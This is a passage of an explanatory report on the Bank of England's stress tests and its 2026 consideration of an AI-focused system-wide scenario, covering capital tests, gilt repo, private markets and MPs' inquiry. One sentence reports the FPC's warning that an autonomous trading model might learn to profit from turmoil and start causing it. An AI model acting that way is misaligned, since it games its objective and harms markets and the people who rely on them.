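# The Bank of England's plans to stress test the effect of AI on UK finance

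## What was reported in October 2026, and how the Bank tests the financial system

A stress test estimates how firms or markets would fare in a hypothetical severe shock. The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, has stress tested the country's largest banks since 2014. It also tests how financial firms would cope with cyberattacks and computer failures. It has begun two wider tests, the second still under way in late 2026, that cover insurers, pension funds and investment funds as well as banks. In October 2026 it emerged that the next of these wider tests might be about artificial intelligence (AI).

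On 21 October, the insurance trade site Claims Journal republished *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report by Tom Rees and Laura Noonan that relies on three unnamed sources. One said that turmoil caused by AI was among the options under discussion for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). In a SWES, many kinds of financial firm say how they would act in the same shock, so that the Bank can see the combined effect. The second source said that the Bank had made no decisions yet about the next SWES, and the third said that there were potential options other than AI.

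Rees and Noonan give no date for the choice, no list of rival subjects and no outline of what an AI scenario would contain. They report that regulators worry that the high valuations of AI companies are a bubble, that AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) could all make the same trades in a crisis and so deepen it, and that the newest AI models could expose weak points in companies' cyber defences. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said of the markets that "everybody's priced to be a winner", and that since the spring AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber". The SWES now under way covers private markets, where funds lend to and own companies outside the public stock and bond markets, and already includes a fall in AI valuations as part of a larger recession.

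Other reports from 2026 link AI to different tests. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the Bank would consider adding an AI shock to its tests of whether banks could survive heavy losses. The aim would be to capture a possible surge in loan defaults by households and companies. In November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank confirmed that its 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test (CORST), which is about keeping services such as payments running, would include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Unlike the CORST scenario, which the Bank has decided to include, the SWES on AI was only an item on a list in October.

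### The authorities

The Bank of England sets interest rates, issues banknotes and has a legal objective to protect the stability of the financial system. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the system as a whole, such as heavy borrowing by hedge funds, and sets policy to reduce them. It publishes its assessment twice a year in the Financial Stability Report. The FPC can also make banks hold more capital. At its meeting on 25 September 2026, it kept one such requirement, the countercyclical capital buffer, at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

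The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is also part of the Bank, but it supervises firms individually. Its main objective is the safety and soundness of the banks, building societies, insurers and large investment firms it regulates. Its secondary objectives are to help competition and to help the UK economy compete and grow. These affect stress testing because a big test takes a good deal of the banks' staff time, and the Bank has to show that the burden is in proportion to what it learns.

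The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is separate from the Bank. It regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and it is the main supervisor of most fund managers. The remaining member of the group is the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* names the FCA and the Treasury as the bodies that work with the Bank and the PRA to keep financial services running.

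This division of labour especially affects a SWES, because the PRA does not supervise many of the relevant firms. For the private markets exercise, the Bank works with the FCA and The Pensions Regulator, and describes participation as voluntary. Private equity houses, pension schemes and a university endowment have signed up.

### Bank capital, and the test a bank can fail

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay on demand or at a set date. It is mainly money from shareholders and past profits that the bank has kept. Capital is not cash set aside, but a source of funding that absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors.

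An imaginary bank has £200 billion of loans, funded by £186 billion of deposits and borrowing and £14 billion of capital. Regulators weight each loan by its risk, because a mortgage for half the price of a house is much safer than a loan to a struggling retailer. If the weights reduce this bank's £200 billion of loans to £100 billion of "risk-weighted assets", its capital ratio is 14 divided by 100, or 14%.

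In a recession, the bank loses £4 billion on borrowers who cannot repay. Its loans are now worth £196 billion and it still owes £186 billion, so its capital falls to £10 billion and its capital ratio to 10%. In practice the ratio would probably fall further, because the remaining borrowers look riskier in a recession and their risk weights rise. If risk-weighted assets rose to £110 billion, the ratio would be about 9.1%. Depositors have lost nothing, but with losses of £15 billion the bank would owe more than it owned.

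Banks must hold a minimum of capital at all times. They also hold extra capital, called buffers, which they may run down in bad times to absorb losses and keep lending. The authorities use the bank capital stress test mainly to help decide how large these buffers should be. The FPC can raise or lower the countercyclical buffer for the whole system, and the PRA can adjust a separate buffer for a single bank.

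The Bank of England set out its stress-testing method in November 2024. It writes a "severe but plausible" scenario, one that is much worse than anyone expects but still believable. It tends to make the scenario harsher when markets are exuberant and milder once prices have fallen, so that banks build up capital in good years. Banks estimate their own losses, and Bank staff check those estimates against results from the Bank's own models. The cycle takes about 11 months. At the end, the Bank compares each bank's lowest capital ratio in the scenario with a "hurdle rate", the level it expects the bank to keep throughout the stress. A bank that falls below the hurdle rate and has too little capital to meet a larger buffer may have to take action to improve its position.

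In the 2025 test's scenario, UK output fell by 5%, house prices fell by 28%, unemployment peaked at 8.5% and the Bank's own interest rate reached 8%, according to Credit Strategy's *Bank of England launches latest Bank Capital Stress Test*. Seven banks and building societies took part, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide. Their combined ratio of the highest-quality capital fell from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), and the Bank did not require any of them to strengthen its capital position.

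The Bank prefers to talk about hurdles, but others talk about passing and failing. Lloyds announced in 2025 that it had "comfortably passed", according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). Royal Bank of Scotland "effectively failed" in 2016 and submitted a new plan to raise its capital, according to Reuters headlines collected in Mehta's *BOE Financial Stability Report* (2016).

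The Bank did not ask any bank for such a plan after its later tests, up to 2024. Because banks held far more capital than before the 2008 crisis, it concluded that testing every bank in full each year was no longer worth the effort. It moved to full tests every other year from 2025, so the next is due in 2027. It made the change partly to make room for exploratory exercises on risks largely unrelated to the ordinary rise and fall of credit. It gave demographic change, climate change and "the adoption of artificial intelligence" as examples of new risks it might study this way. The idea reported in October 2026 had therefore been in print, in a very general form, for almost two years.

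### Five kinds of test

According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing*, the Bank also stress tests insurers and central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee that a trade goes through. Five other kinds of test matter more for the discussion of AI. The last of them, CBEST, is a programme of simulated cyberattacks.

| Test | Who takes part | What is shocked | What is measured | Can a firm fail? |
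|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital stress test | The largest UK banks and building societies | Banks' balance sheets, by a deep recession | The low point of each bank's capital ratio | Yes, in effect: a bank below the hurdle may have to improve its capital position |
| Desk-based stress test | Bank of England staff, with little or no input from banks | Banks' balance sheets, on paper, often in more than one scenario | The capital of the banking system as a whole | No |
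| SWES | Banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers, all voluntarily | A market, or the wider financial system | What firms would do, and whether their reactions make the shock larger | No |
| CORST | Firms that matter to the whole system, voluntarily and in rotation | Vital services, for instance by the loss of a cloud computing provider | How firms respond and recover, and the effect on financial stability | No |
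| CBEST | One firm at a time, usually at a regulator's request | The firm's live computer systems | How well the firm prevents, detects and answers an attack | There is no pass mark, but the firm must plan repairs and the regulator supervises them |

A desk-based test is quick because Bank staff do nearly all of the work with their own models. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they ran one in reverse, starting with a loss of capital and working out how bad the economy would have to get to cause it. The method's drawback for AI is that it relies on models of how recessions hurt banks, and the Bank has observed that tests of risks with little previous assessment usually benefit from having firms take part.

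CORST and CBEST both cover cyberattacks, but in a CORST firms model a hypothetical disruption, provide data and discuss their responses in workshops, and nobody attacks their systems. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists a 2022 exercise on corrupted data in a retail payment system, a 2024 exercise on wholesale services (those financial firms provide to one another), and the current exercise, launched in April 2026, on the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank publishes general findings and uses them to judge whether problems at a few firms could spread.

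A CBEST assessment, by contrast, is a real break-in to a firm's computer systems, carried out with the firm's consent. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes four phases. First, the firm agrees with its regulator which important services to target, and hires two accredited companies. One company then studies who might attack the firm and writes scenarios based on what such an attacker could find out. The other carries out the attack, while only a small control group inside the firm knows that it is a test. Finally, the firm finalises a plan to fix the weaknesses that the testers exploited. The testers attack live systems, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*, because the regulators want to see whether the firm's staff notice.

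Attackers often get in through ordinary weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) drew on 13 assessments from that year, and the weaknesses it describes include unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. Attackers can exploit all of these without AI, and the worry is more that AI lets many attackers find them quickly. The Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do.

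What the Bank can learn about AI's effects depends largely on which test it includes AI in. If the scenario were that AI companies' shares lost half their value, a bank capital test would give a good estimate of the big banks' losses on their loans and trading positions. It would show much less about pension funds and hedge funds that had to sell other assets at the same time to raise cash, or about how those sales affected prices. The SWES exists to study this process, called amplification, in which firms' reactions to a shock make the shock larger. AI agents that trade alike pose a similar problem, because each firm might look sound by itself while the damage would come from all of them acting at once. A CBEST assessment would miss this, however well it probed a firm's defences.

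A wider test has drawbacks. The private markets SWES has 46 participants, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), and will have taken more than a year from launch to final report. Adding participants also doesn't solve a problem that the Bank acknowledges in its bank tests, which is that there have been few real crises from which to estimate how a hypothetical one would unfold. The Bank can at least look back to 2008 for a deep recession, but a market crash made worse by AI agents has no such precedent, and participants would have to judge how their own systems, and everyone else's, would behave.

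## The two system-wide tests so far, 2023 to 2026

### Why testing firms one at a time misses amplification

A test of a single firm takes the fall in prices as given, so it leaves out amplification. For example, a hypothetical investment fund holds 100 of assets, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowing. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is ten, which is the most its lenders allow. If prices fall by 3%, the assets are worth 97, the fund still owes 90, and it has 7 of its own money left. With 7 it can hold only 70 of assets, so the loss of 3 forces it to sell 27 and use the proceeds to repay debt.

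If many funds do this at once, their sales push prices down again. The table shows what happens to the fund in a second round, assuming the sales lower prices by another 2%.

| Step | Assets | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Prices fall by 3% | 97 | 90 | 7 | 13.9 |
| The fund sells 27 and repays debt | 70 | 63 | 7 | 10 |
| Everyone's sales lower prices by another 2% | 68.6 | 63 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
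| The fund sells another 12.6 | 56 | 50.4 | 5.6 | 10 |

A test of this fund alone would probably reveal little wrong, because the fund survives a 3% fall with most of its own money intact, and selling 27 looks like careful risk management. A regulator could include the extra 2% in the scenario from the start, but would have to guess the figure, which depends partly on how much the funds have borrowed. A fund with 20 of its own money behind the same 100 of assets would have to sell only 12 to return to its original leverage of five.

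Single-firm tests also miss conflicts between firms' plans. A fund might plan to borrow more from its bank in a crisis instead of selling assets, while the bank plans to lend less. Each plan looks reasonable on its own. In a SWES, the Bank of England compares the plans, tells participants the combined result, and asks them again what they would do.

### The first SWES: ten days of falling bond prices

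Two crises led the Bank to try this. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors around the world sold even safe government bonds to raise money, in what became known as the "dash for cash". The second crisis, in September 2022, involved the UK's liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Pension schemes use these funds to hold more UK government bonds, known as gilts, than they could afford outright, so that their assets rise and fall with the cost of the pensions they have promised. The funds borrow to do this, so when gilt prices fell sharply, they had to find cash for their lenders. They sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices lower still, much as in the example. LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, according to the Bank of England's (2024) final report on the first SWES. The Bank intervened in both crises to calm the markets.

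The Bank of England launched the exercise in June 2023 and described it as the first of its kind in the world. Central banks had studied whole financial systems before, but mostly with computer models, which are poor at capturing how firms behave under pressure. According to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the first round of responses came in November 2023, an update in June 2024 and the final report in November 2024, 17 months after the launch.

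About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties took part. The Bank of England chose them to cover most of the markets it cared about. They accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023, and for more than 90% of LDI funds that use borrowing. Bank staff also spoke to about 20 other firms, including rating agencies and non-bank trading firms.

In the scenario, geopolitical tensions rise suddenly and markets fall for ten working days. Gilt yields, which rise when gilt prices fall, go up by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on good-quality sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in the dash for cash. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults. Rating agencies downgrade several countries, including the UK, and sovereign wealth funds announce that they will hold less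 of rich countries' debt. The shock is broader than either of the earlier crises because it combines the worst parts of both, although share prices fall by less than in some past episodes.

The Bank gave participants daily figures for about 40 market prices and other variables. In Round 1, the non-banks modelled their losses day by day and explained what they would do about them and why. Banks reported how they would treat those firms as clients. Bank of England staff then added up the answers, scaled them to allow for firms outside the exercise, and looked for cases where one firm expected another to do something it did not intend to do.

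In Round 2, the Bank and its fellow regulators showed participants what they had found and made the scenario worse where the first answers pointed to trouble. Corporate bonds fell further, and borrowing against gilts became harder. Firms could revise their answers, and the Bank asked them "what if" questions. When it asked banks how they would share out a 15% cut in their lending against gilts, their answers implied that such lending to hedge funds would fall by about 30%.

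### What the firms said they would do

When prices move against a firm that has borrowed against bonds or bet with derivatives, it must hand over cash or securities to meet a margin call. Over the ten days, non-banks faced margin calls of about £94 billion, nearly all of them on pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers.

These firms coped much better than in 2022. They met about £80 billion of their needs by pledging securities they already held, mostly gilts, instead of selling them. After the 2022 crisis, regulators had told LDI funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 250 basis points, more than twice the rise in the scenario. LDI funds had also shrunk, with the pension promises they covered falling from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to about £600 billion two years later.

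The difficulty came when firms hurried to refill the buffers they had just used. LDI funds asked their pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion. Most schemes would raise the money by selling assets from a list agreed in advance, whatever the price. Insurers sold bonds that they feared rating agencies would downgrade, some while still far from their own risk limits. No firm behaved recklessly, but they were all selling at the same time, and the market was too small to absorb the sales.

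That market was sterling corporate bonds. The Bank of England found that banks were willing to buy and hold about £4 billion of these bonds in total, with five banks accounting for 85% of this. Banks quickly reached their limits, leaving about £3 billion of sell orders without buyers. When the Bank lowered prices in Round 2, about £2 billion remained unsold. Investors who might have bought at low prices said they would need weeks or months. Many had little spare cash, some could not buy without borrowing, and others wanted time to check the companies that issued the bonds. The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity".

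However, it did not find a downward spiral. The sellers did not need much more cash as corporate bond prices fell, so the lower prices caused few further sales. The process stopped after the first round of selling in this market, whereas it continued in the worked example and in gilts in 2022.

The gilt market held up. Non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, and banks and hedge funds bought nearly all of them. But these sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms. Another £0.5 billion of sales, far less than the £38 billion of 2022, would have used up the rest if all were in gilts with 15 years or more to run.

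The clearest clash of plans was in gilt repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which a firm sells a gilt for cash and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price. Hedge funds and LDI funds use repo to pay for the gilts they hold, and many other firms use it to raise cash quickly. More than half of the fund managers in the SWES counted on extra repo for at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks would have renewed existing loans for almost all participating clients, but would have increased lending to fewer than 20% of them. The banks had enough money to lend more, but held back mainly because they feared that clients would default.

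This did little damage in the scenario because few firms urgently needed extra repo. It could do much more damage in a crisis where many did.

Firms also misjudged margin calls from central counterparties. The typical bank extrapolated from recent crises and expected one type of margin to increase by nine times as much as the central counterparties projected. The central counterparties had already built those crises into their models, so their demands rose less. The error was on the safe side, but the Bank of England noted that the same reliance on past crises could lead firms to underestimate the next crisis.

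All these results rest on what firms said they would do. In a real crash, traders could be more cautious, or more frightened, than their employers' written answers suggest. The sample was also tilted towards large firms. Bank staff had to simplify markets where some participants trade at extremely high speed, and ten days was too short to show whether borrowers would default on their bank loans. The Bank therefore treats the exercise as a guide to how firms behave and affect each other, and puts less weight on the exact figures.

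The figures were also soon out of date, which put the finding that the gilt market could cope in some doubt by the time the Bank published it. They start from firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By the time of the final report, hedge funds had become net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the shock hit in October 2024, and banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds could sell up to £5 billion more gilts. That would more than double the sales in the SWES and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy.

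### The gilt repo market after the first SWES

The first SWES led to a long argument about repo, and hedge funds kept borrowing in the meantime. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, put their net gilt repo borrowing at £85 billion in late June 2026 in *Gilt edged resilience*. She does not regard this as bad in itself, since hedge funds have been buying gilts while pension funds want fewer of them. But she is concerned that hedge funds can withdraw quickly, and that trouble in one country's markets can make them sell in another's.

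The Bank's most concrete step was to create an emergency lending facility, which opened for applications in January 2025. It allows the Bank to lend cash directly to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds, against gilts, if the gilt market breaks down. Previously the Bank could reach these firms mainly through banks, and the SWES had shown that banks might not pass the money on. The Bank does not list hedge funds as eligible.

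In September 2025 the Bank of England asked the industry about two possible reforms, which it summarised in a news release. One is greater use of central clearing, in which repo trades go through a central counterparty. This protects each side if the other defaults. It also lets a bank offset more of its loans against its borrowings, which leaves it more room to lend.

The other is a minimum "haircut", the gap between the value of a gilt and the amount a firm can borrow against it. With no haircut, a hedge fund can borrow £100 against a £100 gilt, so it needs none of its own money for the trade. With a 2% haircut, it can borrow only £98 and has to put in £2 of its own, which limits its leverage on the trade to 50 times. About half of haircuts in the part of the market without central clearing are zero, according to Breeden.

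In April, the Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026) summarised 40 written responses. Most firms opposed making clearing or minimum haircuts compulsory for everyone because of the cost, and some warned that trading would move to other products. Firms also argued that banks already manage the risk by looking at a client's whole portfolio, so a zero haircut on one trade can be sensible. Their stronger argument was that some banks gave struggling clients extra time to meet margin calls in the 2022 crisis. A central counterparty could not have done so, because a missed payment triggers its default procedure.

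Breeden responded to the claim about portfolios by saying that only a few large banks seem to manage margin this way formally, and that competition for clients probably explains some of the zero haircuts. She added that if banks do set margin across the whole portfolio, a higher haircut on gilts would not necessarily cost clients more, because banks could ask for less elsewhere. On clearing, she cited Bank research showing that full central clearing during the dash for cash would have let banks offset another £81 billion of gilt repo and raised their average leverage ratio, a measure of capital against total exposures, by 3 basis points. She called that meaningful, although 0.03 of a percentage point is a modest gain for such a large change to the market. The firms gave the Bank few figures to support their warnings about cost.

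The Bank intends to publish an update, possibly with proposals, in early 2027, a little over two years after the SWES report. Breeden expects reform to take "years, not months".

The SWES report warned that money market funds, where companies and investors keep spare cash, might let their large voluntary reserves shrink as memories of 2020 faded. In June 2026 the FCA told the funds that it expected them to hold more in reserve.

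Market events in 2026 also partly tested the SWES. After war broke out in the Middle East in late February, hedge funds cut their positions and made the swings in gilt yields larger, according to the Bank of England, but repo kept working and the market absorbed the selling. This fits fairly well with the first SWES, which found that firms' reactions would amplify a shock, but that the gilt market could bear this as long as banks kept renewing their loans.

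### The second SWES: private markets

The Bank launched its second SWES in December 2025, this time on private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Private credit funds lend to companies directly, as a bank would. The Bank put their combined size at around $11 trillion worldwide, up from $3 trillion a decade earlier. In the UK, companies backed by private equity account for up to 15% of corporate debt and employ more than two million people, about a tenth of the private sector workforce. The industry has not been through a long recession at close to its present size, and regulators have poor data on it.

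The 46 participants are 17 alternative asset managers (firms such as Blackstone, KKR and Apollo that run private equity and private credit funds), 11 banks, 12 pension schemes, insurers and other investors, and 6 managers of more conventional funds. The 17 alternative asset managers have recently handled about a third of UK private equity buyouts that use borrowed money, and about half of UK private credit.

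The Bank of England began by collecting data and published the main results in July 2026. The 17 managers reported investments in over 520 UK companies, whose revenue totalled more than £230 billion. About 440 of the companies had borrowed from private credit funds, about 130 had private equity owners, and some had both. The median company had net debt of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

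At that level of debt, a company that earns £20 million a year on this measure would owe £120 million. At an interest rate of 8%, it would pay £9.6 million a year and have a reasonable margin. At 18%, it would pay £21.6 million, more than it earns. In the scenario the Bank later wrote, the cost of new borrowing for risky companies reaches about 18%.

Most of the companies would not have to pay that rate straight away, because only about 5% of the private credit debt falls due by the end of 2027, when the scenario is at its worst, and half falls due by 2030. Loans with floating rates, though, would become more expensive as soon as interest rates rose. The danger therefore develops more slowly than in the gilt market, and it depends on whether companies can still find lenders when they need to refinance.

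The funds also differ from those in the first SWES. Investors in 96% of the UK private equity holdings have no right to take their money out before the fund ends. In just under a quarter of the private credit holdings by value, investors can ask for their money back at intervals, typically every three months. Around half of the funds appeared to have little or no borrowing secured on their assets. A sudden rush to sell like the one that hit LDI funds is therefore less likely. But the companies the funds invest in owe a great deal, and the same banks, insurers and pension schemes provide much of the money. If these lenders and investors all held back at once, healthy companies might struggle to borrow.

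### Five years of recession

The Bank of England published the scenario on 19 June 2026. Geopolitical tensions break up world trade, energy prices rise sharply and hardware for technology products runs short. This raises inflation and lowers output at the same time, so central banks put interest rates up during a recession. The main UK figures are:

- Inflation peaks at 7%, and the Bank's own interest rate also peaks at 7%.
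- Output falls by 4%, reaching its low point in the second year.
- Share prices fall by 35%, most of it in the first year.
- Unemployment peaks at 7.5%.
- Growth averages only 0.7% a year from the third year to the fifth, and output ends the five years still 2% below where it began.

In the scenario, output falls less than in the 2008 crisis or the 2025 bank capital test, but recovers more slowly. The slow recovery suits a test of private markets, because a fund can often wait out a short recession by extending its loans or delaying the sale of a company. Several large companies with private equity owners also default, lenders discover cases of fraud, and a large foreign life insurer suffers heavy losses on its private investments.

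The Bank sent firms about 200 sets of figures and asked them to work out the effects on their portfolios and how they would respond. Its questions, set out on the same day, are mostly about whether funding would remain available. It wants to know how managers would treat companies in difficulty, whether pension schemes and insurers would cut back, and whether companies that lost one source of credit could turn to another. It is also looking for disagreements over what private assets are worth. Funds value these assets infrequently and rely on judgement, so a lender and an owner could enter a recession with quite different valuations of the same company.

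Reactions may also soften the shock. Some funds in the scenario use their spare cash to buy cheap assets or help companies reduce their debts. The Bank will ask participants when they would do this, and whether they would first have to raise the money from other investors. In the first SWES, many firms that might have bought corporate bonds were not ready in time.

As in the first SWES, firms will see the combined results of Round 1 and may then change their answers. The timetable has slipped a little. The Bank of England had planned to start the scenario phase in early 2026 and publish the final report in early 2027. It released the scenario in June, and by July it was planning to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told a member of the House of Lords in the *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that the Bank wanted to move quickly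 but had to limit the burden on the firms taking part.

Bailey also expected the Bank to publish the Round 1 results during 2026, and the Bank repeated this in June. As of early December, the press seems to have reported no such results, only the data from July, which describe the companies and funds before the shock. The public therefore can't yet tell from the exercise whether private markets would amplify a recession.

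### AI in the private markets scenario

AI appears in the scenario in two ways, but it does not cause the recession. First, the Bank of England assumes that investors mark down the value of software and service companies because they expect AI to disrupt them. The worst affected are companies with a small "moat", meaning little to protect them from competitors. Second, expensive energy and scarce hardware hold back AI itself. AI costs more to use, developers release new models more slowly, and the hoped-for productivity gains are late. This is one reason the recovery is so weak from the third year onwards.

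The two assumptions are in some tension, because slower AI development would give software companies longer to adapt, so investors might worry less about them. Both assumptions can hold if investors look many years ahead and the shortages last only a few years, but the Bank does not explain in the narrative how it weighed one against the other.

In the scenario, shares in UK technology companies fall by 50% over two years and their revenues by 20%. The Bank applies the same falls to industrial, property and financial companies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in technology is due to AI. Technology revenues do, however, take longer to recover than those of industry or property. Information technology is one of the five sectors that make up over 85% of the participants' UK private investments, so this part of the scenario affects many of the companies the exercise covers.

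Still, the exercise leaves out a good deal about AI. In its narrative, AI mainly lowers the value of companies it threatens to replace, and there is no separate collapse in the value of the companies that build it. The shortages and the general fall in technology shares would affect AI developers, but the exercise would capture little of their investors' losses, because it concentrates on finance for UK companies and most of the largest developers are American. It also does not focus on venture capital, which funds many AI start-ups, or on infrastructure, which includes many data centres.

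The scenario also leaves out AI agents that all sell at once, an AI-enabled cyberattack, and a rapid advance in AI that puts large numbers of people out of work. Unemployment does rise, but because of the recession. A bank or fund could answer every question in the exercise without considering how its own AI systems would behave in a crisis. The Bank examined a fall in the value of AI companies in a separate scenario, which it published in July 2026.

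## Parliament's call for AI stress tests and the Bank's reply, 2025 to July 2026

### Four ways AI could harm the financial system

In February 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services. Two months later the FPC gave its view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Financial firms were then most willing to use AI for routine work, such as streamlining internal processes, detecting fraud and helping customers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, firms said 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The FPC considered a future in which AI did more, and identified four ways it could threaten the financial system as a whole.

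One risk comes from using AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, such as whom to lend to and what to charge for cover. Suppose many banks build their lending models from the same free, open-source component, and a flaw in it makes some borrowers look safer than they are. The banks would all lend too much to those borrowers at too low a rate, and later take losses at the same time. They might then cut lending to everyone else. The FPC compared this with the years before 2008, when lenders and investors collectively misjudged the risk of debt. In 2025 banks had only begun to use AI in managing credit risk, but insurers already used it widely to set prices.

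AI could also affect financial stability through its use in markets. Funds whose trading models share data or a similar design could end up holding the same assets and, in a crisis, all sell at once. The FPC also warned that a model acting on its own might learn that it earns more in turbulent markets and start to cause turbulence. But AI could also make markets safer by helping funds manage their risks, so that fewer have to sell in a hurry. Autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used.

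The third channel is dependence on AI suppliers. If many banks relied on one company's model to serve their customers, a failure at that company could stop them all from making urgent payments. The FPC pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused computer failures around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. Keeping a second supplier protects a bank only if it can switch quickly.

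The last channel is cyberattacks. Criminals could use AI to trick a bank's employees with fake recordings, or could corrupt the data a firm uses to train its models. If several large firms used the same model, one method of attack might work on all of them. But firms can also use AI to detect attacks, and the FPC could not tell whether criminals or firms would gain more.

The FPC planned to monitor these risks through surveys, market data and supervisors' conversations with firms. It also listed tests it might run later, depending on how the risks developed. These included system-wide exercises on AI, which could themselves use AI, and operational tests of the threats AI makes possible. The FPC published this list nine months before MPs called for AI stress testing, but it did not commit to either kind of test.

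The FPC reviewed the evidence again on 27 March 2026 and found that firms had still not adopted generative AI (which produces text, images or code) or AI agents in a way that endangered the whole system, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). But it now expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to use advanced AI. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. A year earlier, it had treated such agents mostly as a future possibility.

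### What MPs heard and what they recommended

The committee collected evidence through most of 2025. It questioned insurers, wrote to AI providers in September and received their answers by early October, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). On 15 October it questioned officials from the Bank and the FCA, and UK Parliament has published the transcript.

Several MPs asked whether firms understand the AI they use. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood it. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, replied that the understanding a firm needs depends on what it could lose, and that an AI research assistant is much less risky than an AI trading agent. David Geale of the FCA said "I did not understand it" would be no defence for a firm. However, he knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its managers did not understand their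 AI well enough.

Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited models of complex mortgage investments in New York in 2007, said he had not had a clue what was in them and now felt some déjà vu. Hall answered that the firms that lost most in the financial crisis had not realised how much depended on a single assumption, that mortgages in different parts of the United States would not default at the same time. An AI model could depend in the same way on something that hardly matters in normal times. Hall suggested using AI to attack such a model and find the conditions in which it fails.

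That would stress test a model, but it would not catch everything that worried Hall. A very good trading model could win so much business that most of the market came to rely on models like it, and an unexpected shock would then hit them all. He compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He said the fund had taken far too much risk, although its model had not become wrong. Checking each firm's model for flaws would not reveal this danger, because it could arise even if every model were sound.

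The hearing also covered suppliers. In the 2024 survey, the three largest providers accounted for almost 75% of cloud computing and 45% of AI models, and their share of models had almost doubled in two years. Hall said that the Bank already uses its operational tests to check how firms would recover if one of these services failed.

Another MP, John Grady, asked whether the Bank had done any contingency planning for a market crash driven by AI. Hall did not describe any. He said that the first SWES had not been about AI, but that the Bank could run the same sort of exercise with an AI scenario as the risks developed and people could think of one. He thought this "could be pretty valuable".

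In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and of not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major incident involving AI.

The committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to "build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks". It did not say whether this should be a bank capital test or a SWES, suggest a scenario, or set a deadline. It did set a deadline of the end of 2026 for two of its other demands. By then, it wanted the FCA to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand it, and the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight.

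### The Bank's reply of 1 April 2026

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026) agreed with the committee that AI would have broad, complex and probably lasting effects on the financial system. She rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, arguing that it had been working on AI for years and that its rules already cover AI because they apply to whatever technology a firm uses.

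She gave a long list of evidence. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA asked firms how the rules should apply to AI, and many replied that the rules didn't prevent its safe use. In 2023 the Bank issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models. The principles apply to any kind of model, but the Bank wrote them with AI in mind and planned to build on them in 2026. The PRA made AI one of its supervisory priorities for the year. In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium, a forum where outside experts and firms study questions such as dependence on a few suppliers and whether AI could make a market panic spread faster. Late in 2025 the Bank held three discussions with banks and insurers about what was limiting their use of AI. It was also working with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on the risks that frontier AI agents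 could pose to financial stability.

This is a lot of activity, but much of it is surveys, meetings and guidance. These help the Bank see a problem coming but do less to prepare firms for it. Breeden wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified", but the committee had complained about how long the Bank would wait for that justification. She also noted that the industry had welcomed the PRA's approach, which is weak evidence that the approach is safe, since firms have an interest in avoiding new rules.

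Breeden agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were "valuable tools" for understanding AI, especially when nobody knows how quickly its abilities and use will grow. She then described three pieces of work.

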